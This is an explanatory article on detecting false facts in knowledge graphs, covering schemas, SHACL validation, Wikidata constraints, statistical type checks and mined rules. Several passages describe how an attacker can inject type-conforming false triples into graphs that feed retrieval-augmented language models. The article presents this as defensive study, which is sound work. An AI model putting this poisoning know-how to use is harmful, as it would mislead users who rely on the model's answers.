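# Knowledge graph error detection and schema constraints as filters against injected false facts

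## What is a knowledge graph, and how do false facts get into one?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, called *relations*, between *entities* such as people, films, cities and companies. Each fact is a *triple* of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), so "James Cameron directed the 1997 film *Titanic*" becomes (Titanic, directedBy, James Cameron). Triples that share an entity are connected, and a large collection of them forms a network that software can search and follow from link to link. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its current popularity to Google's announcement of its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Volunteers write some of the best-known graphs, such as Wikidata, while software extracts others, such as DBpedia, from Wikipedia. Many companies, including Amazon and LinkedIn, keep private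 ones.

Language models now use these graphs to answer questions, so a false triple can lead to a false answer. The chance of catching the error before then depends partly on how much structure the graph has to check it against.

The *schema* defines most of that structure by specifying the classes of entity in a graph, its relations, and what each relation may connect. The schema of a film graph might contain the classes film, person and city, and a relation directedBy that connects a film to a person. An *ontology* is a schema that also includes logical axioms, such as that nothing is both a person and a city. A *constraint* is a condition that data must meet, such as "the tail of directedBy is a person".

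Candidate A, the false triple (Titanic, directedBy, Paris), breaks the constraint that a director must be a person, because Paris is a city. Candidate B, (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese), is also false, but Scorsese is a person and a film director, so the triple violates no constraint. A triple that violates no constraint is called *conforming*, whether or not it is true.

Even candidate A goes undetected if nobody uses the schema for checking. Hogan and colleagues distinguish a semantic schema, which software uses to infer new facts, from a validating schema, which software uses to test existing facts. If the rule about directedBy is in a semantic schema, the software concludes from candidate A that Paris is a person. This conclusion is a contradiction only if the schema also has an axiom that nothing is both a person and a city. If the rule is in a validating schema, the software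 lists candidate A as a violation.

### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up material on a question and giving it to a language model along with the question. In *KG-RAG*, the material comes from an existing knowledge graph. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into retrieval and generation. If a user asks who directed *Titanic*, the system finds the entity Titanic during retrieval and selects a small part of the graph around it. Some systems pick the triples closest in meaning to the question, and others follow chains of relations outward from the entity. During generation, the system gives the language model the selected triples as text, along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

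If candidate B is among the selected triples, the model receives two directors and nothing to show which one is wrong. It may still answer correctly from what it learned in training, as Zhao and colleagues observed models doing. For a less famous fact, it has less training knowledge to rely on.

Many questions also need more than one triple. Finding the birthplace of the director of *Titanic* takes two, one linking the film to Cameron and one linking Cameron to Kapuskasing, Ontario. If the first triple is false, the answer will be wrong even if the second is correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the film *Manchester by the Sea*, where adding one link between Manchester and England can lead a system to answer that the film was shot in the United Kingdom.

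In *GraphRAG*, a language model first builds a graph from a collection of documents, and the system then retrieves from that graph. Many authors also use the term for systems that read from a ready-made graph, but the difference matters for filtering. A long-maintained graph usually has a schema and a community of people who correct it. A graph that a model has just built from documents may have neither, and without a schema there is little for a constraint to test.

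### The ways in

Software that turns sentences into triples gets some of them wrong, and the kinds of errors vary with the text. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) classifies the errors language models made when extracting affiliation graphs. In one of three sets of relations, 67% of the errors were small misspellings that created a spurious new entity. The other two sets had no such misspellings, and the most common error was mistaking a different entity in the text for the right one (70% and 57% of errors).

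Extraction can also be quite accurate. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research system in which a language model builds a graph as it reads. An audit of 6,014 of the system's triples found 2.4% anomalous. Most of these were relations that the evidence suggested but did not state, and 0.65% of all audited triples had no grounding in the evidence. But the audit compared each triple with its source text, so a triple copied faithfully from a false document would have passed.

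A second source of false facts is entity linking, the step that decides which entity a name refers to. Hogan and colleagues describe two tourism graphs, one for Chile and one for Cuba, that each contain a node named only Santiago. If the graphs are merged, one city appears to lie in both countries. The title *Titanic* is also ambiguous, because Jean Negulesco directed an earlier film of that name in 1953. Software that confuses the two films will list Negulesco as the director of Cameron's, and the resulting triple conforms to the schema as well as candidate B does.

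False facts can also get in through open editing. Wikidata lets users add facts, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes it easy for an attacker to add false ones.

People who cannot edit a graph may still be able to publish text that extraction software will read. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon program, reads the web continuously and adds what it extracts to a graph. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) reports that online casino spam corrupted NELL's list of card games, which came to include the entry "deposit casino bonuses free online list". In samples from three successive periods, 40%, 20% and none of the new card games were correct. The spammers were presumably seeking search traffic and unaware of NELL. An attacker could deliberately poison a graph's source documents in the same way. In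 GraphRAG, where the documents are the graph's only source, anyone who can add a document can add triples.

The last route is direct write access, through an account, a stolen password or a job. Zhao and colleagues study an attacker who can read the whole graph and insert a few triples per question, but cannot delete or change existing triples or see the retrieval software or the language model.

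### Where the 26% figure comes from

An estimate that recurs in the literature is that about 26% of the knowledge graph NELL is wrong. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) repeats it, along with a count of roughly 600,000 false triples, and cites *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022). That paper cites Carlson and colleagues (2010) for a precision of 74% and adds "around 0.6 million inaccurate triples".

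The 2010 paper reports the 26% error rate but not the count of 0.6 million false triples. By then, NELL had run for 67 days and accepted 242,453 facts, so about 63,000 of them were false. The graph would have had to be nearly ten times larger to contain 0.6 million false triples.

The 74% estimate rests on 300 facts. Carlson and colleagues drew 100 from each of three periods of the run, and human judges marked each one true or false. The true share fell from 90% in the first period to 71% in the second and 57% in the third. The average, weighted by the number of facts accepted in each period, is 74%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The decline seems more informative than the average, since it suggests that the true share would have been lower had the run lasted longer. Of the facts, 95% assigned an entity to a category ("Thrasher is a magazine") and only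 5% linked two entities, as directedBy does. The estimate therefore describes an early state of one program, and is almost no evidence about Wikidata or a graph that a current language model extracts.

NELL already used a schema to refuse facts if the entity belonged to an incompatible category or had the wrong type for the relation. The 26% remained after these checks, some of which were loose. The relation productType accepted any "item" as its tail, which let through (Microsoft Office, productType, PC). Between 20% and 44% of the sampled productType facts were correct. Melo and Paulheim also name missing or overly general type limits as a main reason why many wrong relations in DBpedia and NELL escape logical checking.

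### Errors and injected triples

An *error* is a false triple added by accident, and an *injected triple* is a false triple added on purpose. Both can enter the graph the same way, since a careless Wikidata editor and a malicious one fill in the same form. The difference is that the malicious editor chooses which falsehood to add.

Errors in a knowledge graph reflect the process that produced them. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) examines false triples in NELL, including (Fred Goodwin, ceoOf, Scotland), where "Scotland" appears to be a truncated "Royal Bank of Scotland". In another, "two million people" is shorter than Washington, and from that triple NELL inferred that it is also shorter than DC. Carlson and colleagues describe a similar chain. NELL correctly held that cookies are baked goods, learned from this that the phrase "X are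 enabled in" signals a baked good, and so extracted "persistent cookies" as one. A second component, which judged phrases by their wording, also accepted it because it ended in "cookies". Mistakes like these occur in groups that share a faulty pattern, so finding the pattern often makes it possible to remove the whole group.

Some errors are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues give (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China) as a typical real error. Lee was born in San Francisco, in the Chinatown area, and all parts of the triple are related to one another, so a detector cannot assume that errors look odd. The Bruce Lee triple looks normal by accident, but an attacker can choose a false triple because it looks normal. Someone who wants to misattribute *Titanic* has no reason to choose candidate A when candidate B is available. The attacker whom Zhao and colleagues study uses only entities and relations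 already in the graph, because new ones are easier to notice, and prefers false answers of the right type, such as a country when the question asks for one. An injected triple may also have no siblings that would help expose it.

### Why a missing fact proves little

Under the *closed-world assumption*, a fact missing from a database is treated as false. This suits a payroll database, which should be complete, so someone who is not in it is not on the payroll. Large knowledge graphs have many gaps and generally use the *open-world assumption*, which treats a missing fact as unknown. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a graph with no starredIn link from Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, this means Nimoy was not in the film, whereas under the open-world assumption he may or may not have been.

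This makes errors hard to detect, as candidate B shows. The graph contains (Titanic, directedBy, James Cameron), but that triple does not refute B, because a film can have two directors and the graph might have lacked the second. Having few related facts in the graph is also weak evidence against a candidate. A true but obscure fact may have few because nobody has entered them. *Knowledge Graph Quality Management* (Xue and Zou, 2022) lists this difficulty among the reasons quality checks for ordinary databases do not transfer directly to graphs.

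It also leaves researchers without a set of known false triples. A detector that learns from examples needs false triples as well as true ones, so researchers usually make the false ones by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with a random entity. Such a *random corruption* of a true triple about Newton might be (Newton, nationality, Google), which resembles neither the Bruce Lee error nor candidate B. Under the open-world assumption, a triple made this way is occasionally a true fact that the graph was missing.

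*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) discusses one compromise, the partial completeness assumption, under which a graph that lists any director for a film lists them all. If the graph already lists Cameron, candidate B counts as false. But the same assumption rejects Lilly Wachowski as a director of *The Matrix* if the graph lists only Lana Wachowski. And if candidate B enters the graph before the true triple, the assumption rejects Cameron.

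### Filters and how to score them

A *filter* is any check that removes, holds back or down-weights triples before a model uses them. Its *recall* is the share of false triples that it catches. Its *precision* is the share of the triples it flags that are in fact false, and its *false positive rate* is the share of true triples that it flags. (Carlson and colleagues use "precision" for the share of a graph's facts that are true, which is a different quantity.)

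A filter's precision depends heavily on the share of triples that are false. If 26% of 10,000 triples are false, a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 2,080 false triples and 370 true ones, for a precision of 85%. If 2.4% are false, the same filter flags 192 false triples and 488 true ones, and its precision drops to 28%.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing all the errors, including the ones nobody found. *Error Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy* (2018) reports only precision for this reason. It tests filters on Probase, a graph of about 85 million "is a" relations. Volunteers judged a sample of 500 flagged relations. The best filter flagged about 90,000 relations, of which an estimated 91.4% were wrong. But if even 1% of the relations in Probase are false, the filter found only about a tenth of the false ones.

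*Knowledge graph refinement* (Paulheim, 2017) gives the usual classification of the methods. It separates *completion*, which adds missing facts, from *error detection*, which finds false ones, and separates methods that use only *internal* evidence, meaning the graph itself, from those that use *external* evidence such as text. Schema constraints are internal and test whether a triple connects the right kinds of thing. Mined rules are patterns that software finds in the graph, such as that players in a basketball league play basketball, and a triple that conflicts with them becomes suspect. Embedding models represent entities and relations as lists of numbers, which they use to compute a *plausibility score* that measures how well a triple fits the rest of the graph. Verification by a language model uses external evidence, either from the model's training or from documents it looks up. Weighting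 by source relies on *provenance*, the record of where a triple came from. It fits Paulheim's division less neatly, because the record may be inside the graph while the grounds for trusting a source are usually outside it.

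## What can schema and type constraints catch?

Semantic schemas, used to infer new facts, and validating schemas, used to test existing ones, are written in different languages. All of these languages work on graphs in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for triples from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### Inference with RDFS and OWL

In RDF Schema (RDFS), the simplest schema language for RDF, a relation can have a *domain*, the class that its heads belong to, and a *range*, the class that its tails belong to. A *reasoner* is a program that derives whatever follows from the triples and the schema. Suppose the range of directedBy is Person. Given candidate A, the false triple (Titanic, directedBy, Paris), the reasoner adds the triple (Paris, type, Person). It reports no error because RDFS cannot express that two classes share no members.

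This behavior is deliberate. DCMI's *Domains and Ranges*, a note from the body that maintains the Dublin Core vocabulary for describing documents, gives the purpose of domains and ranges as enabling inferences. In 2018 DCMI replaced most of its own domains and ranges with the looser "domain includes" and "range includes". The looser forms lead to fewer wrong conclusions but leave less to check a triple against.

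The Web Ontology Language (OWL) provides the missing axiom, *disjointness*. If the schema declares that nothing can be both a person and a city, the reasoner derives a contradiction from candidate A. But the contradiction depends on four statements together: candidate A, the triple that makes Paris a city, the range of directedBy, and the disjointness axiom. At least one of them must be wrong, but the reasoner can't determine which. Deleting (Paris, type, City) would restore consistency, as would deleting candidate A.

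OWL also treats limits on the number of tails differently than ordinary databases do. A relation is *functional* if each head has at most one tail. Suppose directedBy is functional and the graph lists both James Cameron and, through candidate B, Martin Scorsese as directors of *Titanic*. In OWL one thing can have several names, so the reasoner infers that Cameron and Scorsese are the same person. It finds a contradiction only if the graph also states that they are different people. If an axiom requires every film to have a director and the graph lists none for a particular film, the reasoner infers that the film has a director whom the graph does not name.

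### Validation with SHACL and ShEx

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) and Shape Expressions (ShEx) are languages for testing data against *shapes*, which are lists of conditions that a certain kind of entity must meet. In the SHACL shape for films below, names that begin with "ex:" belong to the film graph, and those that begin with "sh:" belong to SHACL.

```
ex:FilmShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Film ;
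  sh:property [ sh:path ex:directedBy ;
                sh:class ex:Person ;
                sh:minCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:releaseYear ;
                sh:datatype xsd:integer ;
                sh:minInclusive 1888 ;
                sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:imdbId ;
                sh:pattern "^tt[0-9]{7,}$" ] .
```

The shape requires every film to have at least one director, and all its directors must be persons. A film may have at most one release year, which must be a whole number no earlier than 1888, the year of the oldest surviving film. Any IMDb identifier must be "tt" followed by at least seven digits.

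W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) defines how a validator applies such a shape. The validator finds every entity that the graph lists as a film and tests each of its directedBy tails. With candidate A in the graph, the tails for *Titanic* are James Cameron and Paris. Cameron passes because he is a person. Paris is a city, and the graph does not list cities as a kind of person, so the validator reports the film, the relation, the value Paris and the condition that failed. With candidate B, the tails are Cameron and Scorsese, who are both persons, so the validator reports no violations.

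W3C forbids SHACL software to change the graph during validation, so a shape works as a filter only when someone decides what to do with the triples in the validation report.

The result also depends on triples other than the one under test, because the validator looks up types in the graph itself. If the graph doesn't record that Cameron is a person, the true triple about him becomes a violation. If someone adds (Paris, type, Person), candidate A conforms. W3C warns of this kind of problem in a note on security, noting that anyone can add statements about anything in RDF and recommending the use of only trusted and verified sources.

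A reasoner can have the same effect by accident. W3C allows validators to run on a graph that already includes inferred triples. If a reasoner with the range axiom runs first, it infers that Paris is a person, so candidate A passes the test that should have caught it. A team that uses both kinds of language can avoid this by validating before inferring, or by adding a shape that forbids anything from being both a person and a city.

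A shape can also miss a false triple because it doesn't apply to the triple's head. The film shape doesn't check (Paris, directedBy, James Cameron) because it applies only to films, and Paris is not a film. Testing the domain of directedBy requires a second shape that applies to every head of that relation.

### A limit of one director

A stricter shape, with "sh:maxCount 1" added to the conditions on directedBy, limits each film to one director. Candidate B gives *Titanic* a second, so the validator reports a violation.

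But the report lists only *Titanic* and the violated condition, without identifying Scorsese as the error. A filter that drops both triples loses the true one, and one that keeps the older triple has the same weakness as the partial completeness assumption. If the graph never contained the triple about Cameron, *Titanic* has only one director, Scorsese, and conforms to the limit. The limit also rejects correct entries for films with two directors, such as Joel and Ethan Coen's *No Country for Old Men*.

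Limits on the number of values work better for relations that have only one, such as date of birth, but they can expose a false value only if the true one is also in the graph.

### What each kind of constraint can exclude

The table applies the common kinds of constraint to the film graph, with a false fact that each one catches and one that it misses.

| Constraint | Example | Excludes | Lets through |
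|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and range | A director is a person | (Titanic, directedBy, Paris) | (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese) |
| Minimum count | A film has a director | Nothing; it reports gaps | Any wrong director |
| Maximum count, functional relation | A film has one release year | 1953 beside 1997, without showing which is wrong | 1953, if 1997 is missing |
| Disjoint classes | Nothing is both a person and a city | (Paris, type, Person) | (Kapuskasing, type, Capital city) |
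| Value range | Release years start at 1888 | (Titanic, releaseYear, 1797) | (Titanic, releaseYear, 1996) |
| Pattern | An IMDb identifier is "tt" and digits | (Titanic, imdbId, "Titanic1997") | The identifier of another film |
| Custom query | No film appears more than ten years after its director's death | (Titanic, directedBy, Georges Méliès) | (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese) |

Adding a false triple can remove a minimum-count violation. If a shape requires every film to have a director, a film without one violates it, and adding any person as the director removes the violation.

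Custom queries can catch the widest range of errors because they can compare several facts. Méliès is a person and a film director, so a false claim that he directed a film released after his death in 1938 would pass the type check, but a query comparing death and release dates would flag it. However, someone has to think of each rule, and rules about the world have exceptions. The same query would flag the true fact that Orson Welles directed *The Other Side of the Wind*, because he died in 1985 and the film came out in 2018.

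The query also needs arithmetic, which the basic part of SHACL lacks, so such checks have to be written in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 SPARQL Extensions* (2026) describes how to embed them in shapes. Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues (2024) note in *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* that few validators implement features outside the basic part. In practice, this limits who can use these checks.

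The latest finished version of SHACL dates from July 2017, and its successor, SHACL 1.2, is still a draft. Car (2025) announced hopes in November of advancing the core document to Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of W3C's process, but the August 2026 version is still a Working Draft. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Profiling* (2026), a companion document dated December 4, 2026, is also a Working Draft.

Two of the additions matter for filtering. First, a shape will be able to require that a triple have metadata, such as its source, and to set conditions on that metadata. A validator could then reject every directedBy triple without a source, though it would not check whether the source supports the triple. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* of SHACL 1.2 Rules also introduces rules that derive new triples, so the order of inference and validation will matter within SHACL too.

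### Constraints on Wikidata

Wikidata checks its data with *property constraints*, which editors attach to relations in Wikidata's own format rather than in OWL or SHACL. According to Ferranti and colleagues, the number of constraint types grew from 19 in 2015 to 32 in 2023, and about 99% of Wikidata's relations have at least one constraint.

For the relation "occupation", for example, *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) lists eight classes that the head may belong to, including human, animal, robot and fictional character. The tail must be an occupation or something similar, and any entity with an occupation must also have a type. Editors can name exceptions, and the head constraint has one, "prescriber", meaning a person legally empowered to write prescriptions. The head constraint has to be broad because dogs and robots can have occupations too,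 so it lets a great deal through.

Wikidata saves an edit that violates a constraint and shows the editor a warning, according to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker its developers use. The help page describes constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions", as quoted in slides from Data Quality Days (2022), a Wikidata event. Each constraint's status is mandatory, normal or suggested. A mandatory constraint, the strictest kind, applies without exception and must not be violated, according to Wikidata's *mandatory constraint (Q21502408)*.

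In data from December 2020, Shenoy and colleagues found about 37,700 statements that violated a mandatory constraint on the head's type (0.08% of the statements under such constraints). The violation rate was 0.76% (3.6 million statements) for normal constraints and 20% for suggested constraints, which covered only a small group of statements. Violation rates for the tail's type were lower in all three groups.

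These figures are not error rates, because some violations come from flaws in the constraint. The relation "towards" requires its head to be a transport stop, and all 64 statements that used it violated this. In 28 of them the head was a vein, because editors had used "towards" for the direction in which blood flows. A filter that deleted violations would have deleted those statements. Another relation puts items on the to-do lists of Wikimedia projects and does not record facts about the world. All 331,026 of its statements were violations, and they account for about 30% of all tail-type violations in the study.

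Other violations point to missing information. If the graph records that one person is the spouse of another but not the reverse, either the reverse triple is missing or the recorded one is false, and the violation does not show which. When Ferranti and colleagues ranked constraint types by number of violations in December 2022, three of the top five required further information to be present, and none of the five was a type constraint.

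Shenoy and colleagues also checked how often deleted statements had violated constraints, which gives a rough idea of recall. They collected 76.5 million statements that editors had removed since 2014 and not restored. Among the removed statements subject to a mandatory constraint on the head's type, 33% had violated it, about 400 times the rate among current statements. For normal constraints the figure was 15%, about 20 times the rate among current statements. A type violation is therefore a strong warning sign, but most of the removed statements subject to these constraints had satisfied them.

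Neither percentage is an accurate measure of recall. Editors see the warnings, so they probably delete some statements because of a violation, which inflates the figures. Removed statements were also not necessarily false. In 28% of cases, editors had merged the head or tail with a duplicate entry, and most of the removed dates came back as the same date in a different format.

Constraints that limit a relation to one value can catch a false value even when it has the right type. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* gives place of birth as an example of a relation that generally has one value. If the graph lists San Francisco as Bruce Lee's place of birth and someone adds (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China), the two entries violate the constraint. If China is the only entry, the constraint doesn't catch the error.

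### Learning the expected types from the data

Wikidata has constraints because thousands of people maintain them. Many graphs have none, or have loose ones like NELL's productType, which accepted any "item" as its tail. *Improving the Quality of Linked Data Using Statistical Distributions* (Paulheim and Bizer, 2014) derived the expected types from the graph itself.

Their first method, SDType, fills in missing types by weighted voting. Each relation attached to an entity counts as a vote for the types that usually appear in that position. If nearly all the tails of directedBy are persons, an untyped entity at the end of a directedBy link gets a strong vote for Person. Relations that occur with every sort of entity get little weight because they are weak evidence of type. SDType adds a type if its combined score is high enough, so one false triple does much less damage than it does with an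 RDFS reasoner. Candidate A gives Paris a single vote for Person, against thousands of links that mark it as a place.

The second method, SDValidate, first computes how common the relation is among all the links that lead to the tail. Hardly any of the links to Paris are directedBy, so candidate A goes on to a second step, which compares the types of Paris with the types that tails of directedBy usually have. They overlap little, so the triple gets a low score. Candidate B does not reach the second step because many films link to Scorsese through directedBy.

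DBpedia 3.9 used both SDType, which added 3.4 million missing types, and SDValidate, which removed 13,000 triples, a tiny share of a graph with hundreds of millions. The added types may have done more for error detection in the long run, because a type constraint can test only entities that have recorded types.

Type expectations learned from the graph also reflect its mistakes. If an extractor makes the same type error often enough, the wrong type becomes one of the usual types for that relation, and later triples with the same error look normal.

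### Shapes and graphs from language models

Writing shapes by hand is slow, and shared ones are often of little use. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (2026) reports that *The Shapes of You*, an index of shapes from public software repositories, contains many incomplete or inaccessible files. Several tools therefore generate shapes. Astrea translates the axioms of an OWL ontology into SHACL, while QSE extracts shapes from the data and discards conditions that too few entities support.

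Shapes generated from the data describe what the graph already contains, and they can be very permissive. *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026) shows a ShEx shape that its software generated for the introductions of scientific papers. The shape allows any number of contents and labels, including none, as long as they are strings, so it would catch a number in place of text but very little else. This loose description is enough for the tool's purpose, which is to help language models write correct queries.

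Language models can translate plain-language requirements into SHACL shapes. *PolicyKG* (2026) does this for institutions' written policies, and *NL2SHACL-Bench* tests this kind of translation by pairing descriptions of constraints with reference shapes. A mistranslated shape can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the model writes "director" where the graph uses "directedBy", a condition on the director's type finds no values to test and never reports a violation.

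Other systems use shapes to check graphs that a language model has extracted. *OntoLogX* (2025) builds graphs from cybersecurity logs. It checks each graph's format and then its SHACL constraints, and sends any violations back to the model for correction. If the graph still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system stores an empty graph instead, which discards the true triples along with the false ones.

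*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a similar loop for a graph about machine-learning models that simulate atoms. A repair model receives the violations and the original sources, and the loop repeats until the validator finds no new violations. In the paper's example, the repair added a missing triple. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system that extracts graphs from reports on cyberattacks, also fills gaps. Its most common violation is a missing required property, and an agent then searches for the missing value.

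These loops make graphs more complete and uniform, but the number of violations does not measure how many false triples the loops remove. Suppose a model extracts candidate A as the only directedBy triple for *Titanic*, and the validator reports that Paris is not a person. The model could return to the source and replace Paris with Cameron, replace Paris with Scorsese, or add that Paris is a person. All three repairs remove the violation under the film shape, but only the first gives the right director. Deleting the triple would remove the falsehood, but the validator would then report a film without a director. Access to the original sources, which the loop for the MLIP graph provides, therefore matters more than the number of rounds.

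The best direct evidence on what type checks leave behind is still the 26% error rate among the facts that NELL accepted.

### What conformance proves

A conforming triple has a head and tail from permitted classes, values within permitted limits, and counts that meet the schema's requirements. This is only weak evidence that the fact is true, because it rules out just the errors that the constraints exclude.

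If Cameron and Scorsese are swapped in every directedBy triple of a correct film graph, and nothing else changes, Scorsese becomes the director of *Titanic* and *Avatar*, and Cameron becomes the director of *Taxi Driver* and *Goodfellas*. Every film still has the same number of directors, and all of them are persons. The film shape therefore produces the same report for both graphs, so the report cannot show which one is correct.

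A true triple can also violate a constraint, as the statements about veins did and as a correct entry for a film by both Coens does. A violation is a reason to check a triple, and the strength of that reason depends on how well the constraint fits the world.

Constraints that compare several facts do better on the exchanged graph. A query that compared birth dates with release years to check that directors were adults would flag the triple for the earliest film, since Cameron was 13 when Scorsese's first feature appeared in 1967. But someone would have to think of writing that rule.

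## What can rules learned from the graph itself catch?

Rule-mining software searches a graph for regularities, so people don't have to come up with the rules themselves. AMIE, the best-known such program, mined YAGO2, a graph drawn largely from Wikipedia, and found the rule that if x was born in y, and y is located in z, then x is a citizen of z. The rule has exceptions, because people emigrate and many countries do not grant citizenship by birth. But it checks a citizenship triple against the person's birthplace and the country where that place is located, whereas a type constraint checks only that the tail is a country.

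### How AMIE builds a rule

*AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) describes a search that starts from a bare conclusion, such as "x is a citizen of z", and adds one condition at a time. A condition can introduce a new variable ("x was born in y"), connect existing variables ("y is located in z"), or name a particular entity, as in the mined rule that winners of the Leibniz Prize live in Germany. AMIE outputs a rule only when every variable appears at least twice, so "If x was born in y, then x is a citizen of z" stays in the search queue until another condition connects y to z.

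The number of possible rules grows very quickly with their length, so AMIE discards any rule that reproduces less than 1% of the known triples of the relation in its conclusion. Adding conditions to a discarded rule could not bring it above this threshold, because a further condition cannot increase the number of triples a rule reproduces. AMIE also leaves out a longer rule if it is no more reliable than a shorter version.

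The original program could not finish mining Wikidata in a day. Its successor, described in *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3* (Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek, 2020), handles large graphs in minutes. By default, it considers rules with a conclusion and up to two conditions.

### Support and confidence

The *support* of a rule is the number of its predictions that are already in the graph. Suppose the citizenship rule makes 100 predictions. The graph already contains 70 of them, so the support is 70. Another 20 concern people for whom the graph lists only a different citizenship, and the remaining 10 concern people with no listed citizenship.

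*Standard confidence* divides the support by the number of predictions, which gives 70/100, or 0.70. This counts the 10 people with no listed citizenship against the rule, even though their citizenship is unknown. *PCA confidence* divides the support by only the predictions about people with at least one listed citizenship, which gives 70/90, or 0.78. PCA stands for the partial completeness assumption, which here means that if the graph lists any citizenship for a person, it lists all of them.

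The assumption supplies the counterexamples that graphs rarely store. Lajus and colleagues point out that without counterexamples, a miner would accept "all people play the violin" as long as the graph contained enough violinists. But if some of the 20 people hold two passports and the graph lists only one, a correct prediction of the other still lowers the rule's confidence.

Galárraga and colleagues tested the rules on predictions that were missing from YAGO2. They looked these up in a later version of the graph and checked samples of the rest against Wikipedia. The ten rules with the highest PCA confidence made 135,000 new predictions, of which 39% were correct. The 30 rules with the highest standard confidence made 113,000, of which 32% were correct. These low figures suggest that a rule can do well on entities the graph describes fully and much worse on the others. Galárraga and colleagues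 name finding errors as one use of mined rules, but they tested only the prediction of new facts.

### From a rule to a detector

A mined rule can flag a triple by contradicting it. Suppose the film graph also records who wrote each film, and the miner finds that the writer of a film is often its director. Cameron wrote *Titanic*, so the rule predicts that he directed it, which conflicts with candidate B, (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese). The film shape missed the exchange of Cameron and Scorsese in every directedBy triple, but the rule would catch it because the writing credits still point to the right people. However, the rule would also flag the true triple (Taxi Driver, directedBy, Martin Scorsese), because Paul Schrader wrote that film.

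The citizenship rule shows how much a rule's confidence matters. Of the 90 people with a listed citizenship, 20 conflict with the rule. Mining treats these 20 as exceptions, but error detection flags them as suspicious triples. If 2.4% of the citizenship triples are false, only about two of the 90 are false, so at least 18 of the 20 flags are wrong even if the rule catches both errors. A rule that agreed with 97% of known values would flag about three of the 90, and about two of those could be false.

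AMIE 3 keeps any rule with a PCA confidence of at least 0.1, so a rule can be kept even when nine in ten known values contradict it. That threshold may suit collecting candidate facts for a person to check, but an error detector needs a much higher one.

A detector can also check whether other paths in the graph support a triple. In most film graphs, several paths connect *Titanic* to Cameron, because he wrote and produced it as well as directing it. Candidate B may be the only link between *Titanic* and Scorsese. The lack of other paths is weak evidence of an error, because obscure true triples can also lack them, and some false triples have plenty of support. Bruce Lee grew up in Hong Kong, which is part of China, so a graph with those two facts has a path from Lee to China that makes the false triple (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China) look well supported.

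Niu and colleagues describe a method by Belth and colleagues that learns soft rules, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions, from common patterns in the graph. The rules specify which relations between entities are valid, and the method flags triples that do not fit them as anomalies.

### Mutual exclusion in NELL

NELL's schema kept it from putting an entity in two incompatible categories, such as city and athlete, and also helped it learn. Known cities served as examples of things that are not athletes, and NELL could drop a web list that seemed to contain both. Carlson and colleagues call this *coupling*, because each category constrains what NELL learns about the others.

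NELL never withdrew a fact it had accepted, so when two claims conflicted, it kept the first. For example, if it mistakenly accepted that Phoenix is an athlete, it would then reject the true claim that Phoenix is a city.

NELL's threshold for accepting facts was easier to meet than it looks. For facts found through phrases in text, NELL computed a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of learned phrase patterns that produced the fact. A fact proposed by a single component needed a probability of 0.9, so four patterns, which give 0.94, were enough. The formula treats the patterns as independent, but patterns learned from the same mistaken examples are likely to repeat the mistake. NELL also mined rules from the facts it had accepted and used them to infer new ones. Every ten rounds, a person spent a few minutes removing bad rules, but nobody removed the false facts that the rules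 were mined from.

### A classifier for each relation

AMIE-style rules work one at a time, but PaTyBRED, the system that Melo and Paulheim (2017) present in *Detection of Relation Assertion Errors in Knowledge Graphs*, combines many weak clues. It trains a separate classifier for each relation, using the types of the head and tail and the paths of one or two relations between them. For "lives in", a useful path runs from a person to their spouse and on to the spouse's home. For each relation, the system keeps only the 10 or 25 most informative inputs. The classifier learns from the graph's own triples, which it treats as true, and from random corruptions of them. It then scores every triple and flags the lowest-scoring ones as possible errors.

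The paths are meant to catch errors that types cannot. Melo and Paulheim give the example of a claim that Ronaldo played for Manchester United, attached to the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário instead of Cristiano Ronaldo. Both are footballers, so a type check would not find the error.

One experiment added false triples to seven small graphs by replacing an entity with another of the same type. Two detectors that used only types ranked the false triples about halfway down the list of suspects on average, as chance would. PaTyBRED ranked them much higher, at an average position between the top 2% and the top 25%, depending on the graph. These results come from the best of six configurations for each graph, so they are somewhat optimistic.

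Some of the success may also come from inverse relations, which Melo and Paulheim describe as extremely helpful. A graph may record both that a person wrote a paper and that the paper has that person as an author. A corruption changes only one of these triples, so the missing counterpart reveals the error. This check doesn't catch the error when software misreads a sentence and writes both triples, because neither lacks its counterpart.

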